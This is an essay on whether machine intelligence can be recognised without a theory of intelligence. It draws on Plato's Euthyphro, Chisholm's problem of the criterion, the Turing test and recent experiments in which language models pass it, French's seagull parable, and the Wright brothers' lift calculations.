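# Whether machine intelligence can be recognised without a theory of intelligence

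## The question and what could count as settling it

Artificial intelligence is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do things for which people need intelligence. The field's founders left open whether the resulting machines would themselves be intelligent. One of them, John McCarthy, described the aim as machines whose behaviour people would call intelligent in a human being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that this wording avoids the question of whether such behaviour still indicates intelligence when a machine produces it. Philosophers, engineers and psychologists have argued about this for more than seventy years. They also disagree about what intelligence is, and some of them think that this must be settled first. If they are right, nobody can yet tell whether any machine is intelligent.

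More facts about the machines may not help much. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's language model. Many mathematicians had regarded the hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as the most important open problem in their subject. A language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The proof is millions of lines of Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical arguments mechanically. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that two organisations, including the one behind Lean, confirmed the result the next day, and that people can hardly read the proof.

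Two mathematicians could accept all this and still disagree about whether the system is intelligent. The first agrees with Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, that AI has now overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours, and she sees no point in withholding the word "intelligent" from such a system. The second prefers "artificial general cleverness", a term the mathematician Terence Tao coined before the proof existed. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* describes this as solving complex problems by partly improvised means, such as raw computing power or material from the training data, with strict tests to filter out wrong answers. The second mathematician regards the proof as cleverness on an enormous scale, but not as intelligence. More Lean code would not settle their disagreement,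 because neither of them disputes the proof.

### Four questions that share a word

Their disagreement might be about any of four things, and people who argue about machine intelligence slide between them easily.

The question might be about whether the word "intelligent" applies to Claude. Two people can disagree about this and agree about everything else, much as they can stand in the same drizzle and disagree about whether it is raining. The choice of word still matters a good deal, because in many traditions moral and legal standing depend on states of mind as well as on deeds.

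The disagreement might be about what the system can do. The two mathematicians agree about the proof, but they could still disagree about what else Claude can do. The usual way to find out is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems.

Or they might differ over whether the system will do as well in conditions that nobody has tested. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence on this than it looks. Lean rejects invalid steps, so a system working with it can fail any number of times in private and the public will see only the success. An engineer who wants the same system to judge whether a bridge is safe has no such checker, and she needs to know how it will do on tasks that aren't on anyone's test. Performance in untested conditions is usually the pressing question for people deciding how far to rely on an AI system.

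Finally, they might differ over whether the system works by processes like ours. Tao's phrase is largely about this. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski on the same question. He says that some of what chatbots do appears intelligent, "but if it’s not human intelligence, what is the nature of their intelligence?"

Answering one of these questions does not answer the rest. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, even on sums nobody has tried, but it works nothing like a child carrying the one, and hardly anybody calls it intelligent. A dog cannot add, but its brain is built from much the same parts as ours, and most people grant it some intelligence. If the first mathematician judges intelligence by what a system can do, and her colleague judges it by how the system does it, they can agree on every other question and still disagree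 about whether to call the system intelligent. They may then naturally think they need a theory of intelligence to settle who is using the word properly.

### Three things a theory could be

"Theory of intelligence" can mean a definition of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) defines it as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions.

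It can also mean a justified way of measuring, that is, a test together with reasons to think its scores track intelligence and not just schooling or practice with the format. An IQ test backed by good evidence of that kind would be a theory in this sense, even if the psychologists who gave it could not agree on a definition of intelligence.

A theory of intelligence can also mean an explanation of how intelligent behaviour comes about. Computationalism, the view that all thought is computation, outlines one such explanation. An explanation of human thinking need not settle whether machines can think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on AI observes that computationalism is logically independent of the claim that computers can think. Some computer might think even if human brains do something other than compute, and all thought might be computation even if no artificial computation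 is thought.

People sometimes define a property as the result of a stated test, which is called an operational definition. The best known example in this area is the slogan that intelligence is what IQ tests test, the first of six rival definitions that Chen examines. (The others appeal to complex problem-solving, maximising rewards, adaptation to an environment, efficient learning and prediction.) With an operational definition, we can decide whether a machine is intelligent by giving it the test and reading the score. But nobody can then ask whether the test is a good test of intelligence, because intelligence has been defined as whatever the test measures.

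The kind of theory the two mathematicians need, if they need one, depends on what they are arguing about. An explanation would help with the question about processes, and a sound measure would help with the one about untested conditions. Only the question about the word seems to call for a definition, and the philosophical argument has concentrated on definitions.

### Euthyphro and the demand for a definition

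One position, which can be called the definition-first principle, is that we cannot know whether something is intelligent until we can say what intelligence is. Chen's paper is a current example. It attributes the recurring questions about AI, such as whether intelligence can be achieved artificially at all, to the lack of a concrete definition, and its opening expresses the hope that a good one will end the long debate.

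The principle descends from a conversation in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Outside an Athenian court, Socrates, who faces a charge of impiety, meets Euthyphro, a religious expert who is prosecuting his own father. The father had left a labourer who had killed a servant tied up in a ditch while he sent to Athens for advice, and the man died before the messenger returned. Euthyphro's family think it impious for a son to bring such a case. Euthyphro is sure that it is pious, so Socrates asks him what piety is. Euthyphro offers his prosecution as an example. Socrates replies that he asked for the general idea that makes pious things pious, not for two or three examples. With that idea he would have "a standard to which I may look" when judging anyone's actions.

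Euthyphro's next answer is that piety is what the gods love, but the gods quarrel. Socrates says that people can settle a disagreement about number, size or weight by calculating, measuring or weighing, but become enemies when they disagree about the just and the good. These examples count slightly against his demand for a definition, since scales can settle an argument about weight without anyone having to define weight. Euthyphro changes his answer to what all the gods love, and Socrates asks whether they love it because it is pious. Euthyphro says yes, so his answer gives something true of piety but doesn't say what piety is. After a few more attempts, he says he has to go, and piety is still undefined.

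According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, a Socratic definition must fit every case, fit nothing else, and have explanatory power. For example, a figure is a triangle because it has three straight sides. Even if triangles were the only figures that delighted geometers, that would not make them triangles. By that standard, a test could sort intelligent things from unintelligent ones without error and still not explain what intelligence is.

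The British philosopher Peter Geach thought that this way of proceeding rested on a mistake, and in a 1966 paper on the dialogue he criticised what is now called "the Socratic fallacy". According to Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, Geach took Socrates to believe that you cannot know you are applying a term correctly unless you can give a general criterion for it, and that examples don't help you find out what the term means. Geach rejected both claims. He wrote that "we know heaps of things" without being able to define the terms we use to express them, and that a set of examples can sometimes explain a term better than a formal definition.

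Borges (2018), in *Definição em Sócrates e a crítica de Geach*, quotes an example from Geach in which somebody remarks that machines are not even alive, still less able to think, and is told that he must define "alive". Geach considered this reply a clear example of the fallacy. But if the doubter can deny without a definition that a machine thinks, someone else must be able to assert without one that it does. Geach's argument gives no reason to believe either of them over the other.

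### When the case is in dispute

Scholars still disagree about whether Socrates held the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no text unequivocally assigns it to him, but Wolfsdorf thinks he held a strong form of it about the virtues. The question here is whether the principle is true, and its defenders have two serious replies to Geach.

One of them depends on what "know" means. Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, argues that for Plato a person who claims to know something must be able to explain it, and that there is no fallacy if knowledge is understood this way. Examples can still help in the search for a definition, though we cannot know that they are genuine until the search is over. This rescues the principle, but by the same standard almost nobody knows that their neighbour is intelligent. A requirement that almost everyone fails in the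 easiest cases is no special obstacle to recognising intelligence in machines.

The better reply concedes that people can recognise ordinary instances of courage or piety without a definition, and holds that they need one only when a case is borderline or controversial. Euthyphro's prosecution of his father over the death of a killer is such a case, because Euthyphro, who claims expertise in piety, and his family flatly disagree about it. A machine that proves theorems looks much more like this case than like an ordinary sacrifice, which people can approve of without a theory of piety. Borges adds that Geach never showed the demand for a definition to be a fallacy in every context. It may be idle to ask what "alive" means when the ordinary use of the word is clear enough, yet reasonable to ask what "word" means when the dispute is about whether a proper name is one.

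The Riemann proof has already produced an argument of this type. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that the AI's result is not a proof, because a proof has to be something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. Mathematicians can go for years without asking what a proof is, and the definition came to matter here only because the case was disputed. But the example also shows a weakness in the reply, which is that when a case is controversial enough to need a definition, the definition will probably be controversial too. This definition is new, and those who accept the Lean code as a proof have no reason to adopt a definition that rules it out.

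Geach made a similar point. He said that if the parties broadly agree on examples, they can look for a criterion that fits them, and if they agree on a criterion, they can test the examples against it. If they agree on neither, the discussion is futile, because they cannot tell whether they mean the same thing by the term. The two mathematicians are in a slightly better position. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we do not know what thought or intelligence essentially is, yet almost everyone agrees that humans think. Humans are therefore a paradigm case, an example that nearly everyone accepts and that people can use to fix what a word applies to without defining it.

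Human beings are the paradigm case of intelligence, but that doesn't settle which of their features make them intelligent. They solve hard problems, learn new tasks, have feelings and bodies, and do all of this with brains made of neurons. As long as these features occur together, nobody has to ask which of them the word "intelligent" depends on, but Claude has some of them without the others.

### Starting from cases or starting from a rule

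Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher, gave the modern account of this predicament, which he called the problem of the criterion. He asked what we know and how we are to decide whether we know it. We seem to need an answer to each question before we can answer the other. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on Chisholm's "The Problem of the Criterion"* mentions an example Chisholm takes from Descartes, in which someone has to separate the good apples in a barrel from the bad. To sort them he needs a mark of goodness, but to find that mark he seems to need some apples he already knows to be good. Other philosophers have posed the problem about right action, and it applies equally well to intelligence, where the two questions are which things are intelligent and how we can tell.

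The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* describes the three responses that Chisholm recognised. Particularists start from cases and work towards a rule, methodists start from a rule and use it to decide cases, and sceptics say that neither can begin. Chisholm thought that each response begs the question against the other two and said that the problem "has no solution", but he sided with the particularists. He argued that a rule adopted in advance is both sweeping and arbitrary, and that the one he examined in detail would have excluded much of what people plainly know.

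The same worry arises with intelligence. A rule that counts anything that finds an efficient route to a goal as intelligent may include water running downhill, while a rule that requires human-level conversation excludes every non-human animal. People reject both rules because they are surer of these cases than of the rules, which is the particularist's point. But Chisholm's method is strongest where the cases are clear, and a particularist who starts by listing Claude as intelligent or unintelligent has assumed an answer to the question the two mathematicians are arguing about.

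Many philosophers think Chisholm left out the possibility of starting with cases and rules together and revising whichever fits worse. Scientists often treat words this way. Chen borrows an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The word "fish" once covered whales and dolphins, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because the narrower one was more useful to them. Carnap concluded that we can't clearly say whether such a replacement is right or wrong, only whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. If that holds for "intelligence", a definition could settle the argument about the word only in the sense that people might agree to adopt it, and they would first want to know what it was for.

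One way to make progress without a full definition is to look for a sufficient condition, which guarantees intelligence even though intelligence may also occur without it. Alan Turing, who declined to define thinking, proposed his conversational test in 1950 in roughly that spirit. A machine that passed would qualify, but one that failed might still be intelligent. A 2026 comment in *Nature* that declared human-level machine intelligence already here also had to rely on either a sufficient condition or a definition.

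Another is to ask what sort of property intelligence is, which one can sometimes find out before being able to define it. Being a pump is a functional property because it depends on what a thing does and how its parts work together. A heart and a bicycle pump are both pumps, although one is muscle and the other metal. If intelligence is also a functional property, the fact that engineers built Claude out of silicon, along lines quite unlike a brain's, doesn't settle whether it is intelligent. The second mathematician could accept this and keep his doubts if they are about how the parts work together. He would then have to say which ways of working together count, and it is hard to see how he could do that without at least part of a theory.

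## Turing's test, proposed in 1950 and passed in 2025

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by saying that an inquiry into whether machines can think should start with definitions of "machine" and "think". He thought it dangerous to base these on ordinary usage, because the question would then have to be settled by an opinion survey, such as a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. Instead of defining the terms, he replaced the question with another, which he described as closely related and much less ambiguous.

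The new question is about a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. She can say that she is the woman, but this helps little because the man can say the same. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he gives the woman's part to a man. In the version that most people now call the Turing test, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

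The players type their answers, so the interrogator cannot judge them by voice or appearance but can ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the respondent declines. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After half a minute, the respondent answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not remark on the error, but later he says that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator.

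Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a variant of the game, points out that this was only a forecast, and that the criterion was the comparison with the man. Still, people often treat the forecast as the pass mark. Turing's other prediction was that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This is odd given his remark about the Gallup poll, since it forecasts roughly what such a poll would find.

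One objection to the game, which Turing called "a very strong one", is that a machine might do something that deserves the name of thinking but is very different from what a man does. Such a machine could easily lose, just as a man pretending to be a machine would lose as soon as somebody gave him a long sum. Turing reasonably replied that the objection need not trouble us if a machine does manage to play well, but in doing so he conceded that failing the test proves very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, which an interrogator could expose by asking whether it was a machine. The cognitive scientist Robert French made a similar complaint in 1990, with a parable about a test for flight that only seagulls could pass.

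### What the game was supposed to show

Scholars still disagree about how the second question bears on the first. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* sets out three views. On the behaviourist view, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think, which would make the game an operational definition, like the slogan that intelligence is what IQ tests test. James Moor defended an inductive view, on which success is evidence that the machine imitates, or perhaps duplicates, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. Diane Proudfoot defends a response-dependence view, on which a machine thinks if we react to it in the right way during the game.

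Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, describes the behaviourist reading as the routine one, but that reading fits badly with what Turing said. If thinking were simply success in the game, nothing could think and still fail, and Turing allowed that something might. He was more explicit in a BBC radio discussion. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952 with Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Asked to define thinking, Turing said he did not want to, and that if he had to he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He saw no need for them to agree on a definition. He thought they needed to settle which features of a brain or a person they meant to talk about and which they could leave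 aside.

Someone who rejects the behaviourist reading can still treat passing the game as a sufficient condition for intelligence, so that any machine that passes must be intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a weaker claim to Turing, that a machine's ability to converse with us gives us good grounds for supposing that it has our kind of intelligence. A single counterexample refutes the stronger claim, even one as impractical as Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table. The weaker claim can survive such an example because nobody expects to meet a machine like that.

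Proudfoot's reading starts from a 1948 report by Turing, whose last section is titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing wrote there that the extent to which we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. When we can explain and predict what it does, we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in it. He then described an early form of the game, in which someone plays chess against another person and against a "paper machine", a person who chooses moves by following written rules. The player may find it quite difficult to tell which is which.

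Proudfoot concludes that for Turing our reaction is part of what intelligence is, much as some philosophers think our reactions are part of what makes a thing beautiful. On her account, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in a real game with no limits on the topic. This explains why Turing wanted a judge and deception instead of a list of problems. But his 1948 remark is about when we *regard* something as intelligent, and we can be wrong about that. Turing may only have been describing how we make such judgements.

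### Five minutes with two strangers

For a long time no machine came close enough for these differences to matter. In 2014 the organisers of one contest announced a pass after a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the trial was very small. Interrogators who could compare early language models directly with a person still identified the model more than 90 per cent of the time.

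Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists, released the first results of a much larger experiment in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research (Jones and Bergen, 2026, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*). Each participant played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had up to five minutes to talk to a person and a machine on either side of a split screen. The programs briefly delayed each reply so that their speed would not give them away. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

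The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that replies using hand-written rules. The three language models received written instructions, called prompts. The basic prompt stated that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and it included background such as recent news and the instructions given to the human players. A longer "persona" prompt contained instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after testing five prompts and seven models.

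An interrogator guessing at random would take the machine for the human half the time. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took each system for the human, including a later experiment with fifteen-minute conversations.

| System | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
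| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the actual humans were, and the margin was too large to be luck in either group. The interrogators could usually spot ELIZA, so they were not simply guessing. The result did not depend on haste either. In a longer experiment, 205 people played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, but its successor, GPT-5, still came out slightly ahead of the human witnesses.

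Turing's 70 per cent was for interrogators who identified the machine correctly. The comparable figure for GPT-4.5 with the persona is only 27 per cent, because interrogators mistook it for a human in the other 73 per cent of games. The Prolific interrogators correctly identified ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in just under 73 per cent of their games, within three points of Turing's forecast for the year 2000. ELIZA's result alone is a good reason not to use his forecast as a pass mark.

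### A good name for a teddy bear

French had given a reason to think that such a result was impossible. In a later restatement, he said that a computer would need to have "experienced the world as we humans had" to pass a rigorous test. He thought interrogators could expose it with "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people build up over a lifetime and mostly cannot explain. In one question, he asks for a rating, from 1 to 10, of "Flugly" as a name for a glamorous Hollywood actress, for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film and for a child's teddy bear. Nobody can have learnt the answers, because French invented the name. He still expected most people to find it awful for the actress, good for the accountant and perfect for the bear, partly because it calls up words like "fluffy" and "cuddly". His other questions were about topics such as banana peels as musical instruments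 and the smell of a wet bath towel.

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied by getting human-like answers out of a search engine. His method starts from pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a and b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

If the words are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the score is 0. Turney wanted to rank several choices of b against the same a, so he could drop the logarithm and p(a), which do not affect the order. This leaves p(a and b) / p(b), roughly the share of pages mentioning b that also mention a.

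For the actress, Turney found 12,216 web pages containing both "actress" and "glamorous". On one of them, a word beginning with "Flu" appeared within ten words of "actress". The corresponding figures were 4 out of 21,682 for the accountant and 421 out of 508,833 for the teddy bear. Before searching, he had decided to score the lowest share 1 and the highest 10, and to place the other proportionally between them. This gave 1 for the actress, 2 for the accountant and 10 for the bear, which is the order French gave, although French would probably have rated the accountant higher.

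This evidence is weak on its own. One of the ratings rests on a single web page, and Turney himself worked out how to turn each question into a search. He thought this was fair because the dispute was about unconscious associations, so he could supply the conscious reasoning. Many of the 421 bears were presumably named Fluffy, but that is roughly the association French had in mind, and the search engine could find it because people who knew about teddy bears had written the pages.

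Language models learn from far more text, and the newer experiment supports Turney. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies for interrogators. They suggest this is because the training data contain so many descriptions of being in love or having the wind on one's face. French could answer that he had specified a rigorous test, and that a five-minute chat with undergraduates is not one. But his argument depended on the claim that only living a human life could give a machine human associations, which is now hard to maintain. This is also a problem for Moor's view, because if a machine can get to the same answers from text, its success is weaker evidence that anything inside it resembles a brain.

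### Why the argument went on

One explanation for the continuing dispute is that the test was too easy. Turing imagined a more searching conversation. Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing answered with an imaginary oral examination of a machine that writes sonnets. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Examiners use conversations like this to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could sustain such a conversation.

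Jones and Bergen found that the interrogators, in California and on Prolific, made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They mostly explained their verdicts by the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. One of the more reliable signs of a human was that the witness did not know something. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game may now test how human a system seems. The table supports them, because GPT-4o with the basic prompt did no better than ELIZA, and a good measure of intelligence would separate the two.

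Jones and Bergen resist the idea that the models won by superficial tricks, since a winning machine has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. This is partly right. A model that couldn't follow the conversation would have done badly, however good its slang was. But if interrogators decide largely on style, a machine can beat a person by having the more convincing style, and the models were told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well with the same instruction.

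The experiment still suits some purposes. It directly measures whether a system can make people believe it is a person, and anyone worried about fraud needs to know that, whatever they think about intelligence. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans* quotes Jones saying that people who meet strangers online "should be much less confident" that they are talking to a human.

The persona's effect damages some readings of Turing more than others. GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games with the basic prompt and 73 per cent with the longer one. Nobody would say that an instruction to use slang made it intelligent, so intelligence cannot consist in winning the game. If passing is only a sufficient condition for intelligence, there is no difficulty, because the model may have been intelligent all along and failed for some other reason. The result is awkward for Proudfoot's view, since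 the interrogators reported which witness seemed human, and a witness who seems human because they can't answer a question has not seemed especially intelligent. However, Proudfoot's criterion requires only average interrogators, so if experts could reliably identify GPT-4.5 as a machine, that would weaken the evidence on Moor's view but not on hers.

The test could easily be made harder. Jones and Bergen suggest conversations lasting for hours, expert interrogators, prizes for correct answers and practice with feedback. A machine that passed all this would have shown a great deal about what it can do, and the first of the two mathematicians who disagree about Claude might ask for nothing more. Her colleague, who cares about how the system works, could accept every transcript and still have doubts, just as he does after accepting the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is much harder to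 produce than small talk.

Turing replied to Jefferson that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that another man thinks is to be that man. We avoid this conclusion about each other by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". This answers somebody who demands to feel the machine's feelings, but it does not quite answer the second mathematician, who asks the more ordinary question of how the machine arrives at its answers. We can usually assume that other people arrive at theirs in something like the way we do, but we can't assume this about a machine, and the game keeps the interrogator from looking inside to check.

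So a stricter test would leave part of the dispute unresolved. Asking whether a machine can pass the test can replace asking whether it can think only if everything relevant to thinking shows up in typed conversation. This is much less than a definition of thinking, but it is a substantial claim about what thinking involves, and the game cannot test it. Although Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", he also wrote that he could not abandon it altogether, because opinions would differ about whether the substitution was appropriate.

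## Flight and temperature, recognised before they were explained

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed with Turing that any machine that passed the imitation game would be intelligent. He objected that other intelligent things would fail it, and illustrated the objection with a parable about flight.

On a Nordic island, the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying. It can't be moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, or staying up for a long time, because clouds and smoke do that. And it can't be having wings and feathers, because penguins have both and can't fly. So the philosophers give up on a definition and invent the Seagull Test. They track a real seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another, and they may run any experiment they like. They certify that the machine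 can fly only if they can never tell which is which. If it fails, they pass no judgement, since it may still be able to fly.

The test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps the seagulls of other islands. French concludes that it tests only for flight "as practiced by a Nordic seagull", and that Turing's game likewise tests for intelligence as human beings practise it. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French added a Rock Test for strength, which a person passes by picking up a 5,000-pound rock with bare hands. Lifting the rock is sufficient for being strong, but it is useless as a criterion because nobody will ever do it. Language models have since passed an easier version of Turing's test than the one French had in mind, but his point still holds that something can fail such a test and be intelligent.

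He suggested that philosophers of AI may need "not simply a test for intelligence but rather a theory of intelligence". He expected the theory to deal with abilities such as categorising things, learning new concepts and adapting old ones to a new environment. That sounds more like a definition of intelligence than an explanation of how brains or machines do these things. He also wanted to allow for degrees of intelligence, because a sparrow has more than a spider and less than a dog, whereas a machine either passes the Seagull Test or doesn't.

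But the islanders already have a little theory. Before they invent the test, they agree that flight has something to do with being airborne and that feathers, beaks and hollow bones are probably superficial. That is why they use radar, which shows how a thing moves but not what it looks like, much as typed messages hide a machine's appearance from Turing's interrogator. If they can decide this much without a definition, they might also decide that dipping like a gull is superficial. The people who built the first aeroplanes had to make decisions of this kind, and we know roughly what information they had.

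### What the Wright brothers could calculate

Wilbur and Orville Wright ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio. In 1899 they wrote to the Smithsonian Institution, which sent them technical papers on the aeronautics of the day. According to NASA, researchers already had an equation for lift, the upward force on a wing:

L = k × A × V² × c

Here L is the lift in pounds, A is the area of the wing in square feet and V is the wing's speed through the air in miles per hour. The number k is Smeaton's coefficient, named after the Englishman John Smeaton. It is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot that meets the air face-on at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, c, is the ratio of the wing's lift to the force on such a plate with the same area and at the same speed. If c is 0.5, the lift is half that force.

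People had to find k and c by measurement, not from an understanding of how wings work, and they had measured k badly. They had chosen a flat plate as the standard because it seemed easy to measure, but the flow of air past a plate is unsteady and a speed of one mile per hour is hard to measure accurately. NASA gives published values of k from 0.0027 to 0.005.

The Wrights started with a k of 0.005 and with lift coefficients from the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. On these figures, their 1901 glider should have lifted its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot in a wind of 15 miles per hour, at 5 degrees to the wind. In fact it could barely lift itself, and only at a much steeper angle. The brothers worked out from their own data that k was about 0.0033, close to the modern figure of 0.00326.

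The new value of k explains only part of the shortfall, since it lowers the predicted lift from 250 pounds to 165, still far more than the glider produced. Centennial of Flight's *The Wright Story* confirms that the brothers suspected both k and Lilienthal's coefficients. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel containing a balance that compared the lift of a model wing with the push of the air on a flat plate, and they tested more than fifty models. They found that Lilienthal's figures were correct for his own fairly short, elliptical wings but did not apply to the long, thin, rectangular wings the brothers used.

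The corrected equation can be applied to the powered Flyer of 1903. NASA lists it with 47 square metres of wing, a speed of 15 metres per second and a weight of 3,352 newtons. In the Wrights' units, that is about 506 square feet, 33.6 miles per hour and 754 pounds. In level flight the lift has to equal the weight, so

754 = 0.0033 × 506 × 33.6² × c

and c must be 0.40. The wing had to get two-fifths as much lift from the air as a flat plate of its size would get push, and measurements in a wind tunnel could tell the brothers which shapes would do this at which angles. With the old k of 0.005, the same wing would have seemed able to lift about 1,140 pounds. A designer who believed that figure would have made the wings a third too small.

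None of this explains why a wing produces lift. Engineers came to explain it with the circulation theory. Circulation is the sum of the air's speed along a closed loop around the wing, and it differs from zero when the air flows faster over the top than underneath. The lift on each metre of wing is the density of the air times the speed of the wing times the circulation. Martin Kutta published a first calculation of this kind in Germany in 1902, and Nikolai Joukowski proved the general theorem in Russia in 1906. Ludwig Prandtl's version for wings with ends, like those of aeroplanes, followed in 1918. The Flyer's builders had used none of this theory when it first flew on 17 December 1903.

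### Why nobody waited for the theory

People could agree that the Flyer flew because they could see it do what they wanted a flying machine to do. Orville later described the first flight as one in which a machine carrying a man raised itself by its own power, sailed forward without losing speed and landed at a point as high as the one it started from. These conditions exclude a thrown pebble and a glider that only coasts downhill. They partly define flying without explaining how a wing works. Many people in Europe doubted that the brothers' flights had taken place until Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans in 1908. Hardly anybody who watched him questioned whether it was real flying.

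One borderline case is Clément Ader's steam-powered machine, which left the ground in France in 1890 and travelled about 50 metres at a height of about 20 centimetres. People have argued since about whether this was the first flight. To settle the question, they would have to decide how long and how well controlled a hop must be to count as a flight. That depends on what they want the word for, so a better theory of lift would not help them.

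So the theory the builders needed was a justified way of measuring lift, not a definition of flight or an explanation of lift. They needed it to design a machine that would fly, but an onlooker didn't need it to tell whether the finished machine was flying.

The Wrights would also have needed more theory to predict how the machine would perform in conditions they hadn't tried. Lilienthal's table had already proved unreliable when they applied it to a new shape of wing. Smeaton's coefficient was similarly limited, because it implicitly includes the density of the air and so holds at only one altitude. NASA points out that the early Wright aircraft could not climb high enough for this to matter. At about 3,000 metres, where the Ford Tri-Motor later cruised, the air is roughly a quarter thinner, and the Wrights' value for the coefficient would overstate the lift by about a third. Someone watching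 the Flyer in 1903 could be certain that it was flying without knowing whether it could cross the Alps. An engineer who is happy to call Claude intelligent but wonders whether it can be trusted to judge a bridge is in much the same position.

The mathematician who calls Claude merely clever could reply to the one who disagrees that Claude is more like the pebble than the Flyer. It covers a great distance, but only because the people who wrote its training data threw it. This is a fair use of the parable, since even the islanders agree that being in the air is not enough. But we can tell a pebble from an aeroplane without a theory of lift, because the pebble comes down. If Claude is a pebble, it should fail on problems that are far enough from anything people have written. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is already a long way from that, so he needs to say roughly how much further he expects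 Claude to get before it fails.

### Beaks, feathers and submarines

The AI researchers Hayes and Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that people who wanted to fly had tried for centuries to make a bird, and that the technology advanced rapidly only when its makers gave up the imitation. Some of the earlier machines had a beak on the front. Flapping wings appear in Leonardo's notebooks and again in a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design. Hayes and Ford think the imitation was reasonable at first, because nobody knew how birds flew and copying as much as possible was at least a way to find out which parts were essential.

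Hayes and Ford thought that AI should give up imitation, as aviation had. A winner of the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's test, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. They compared hiding a machine's inhuman talents to "gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane".

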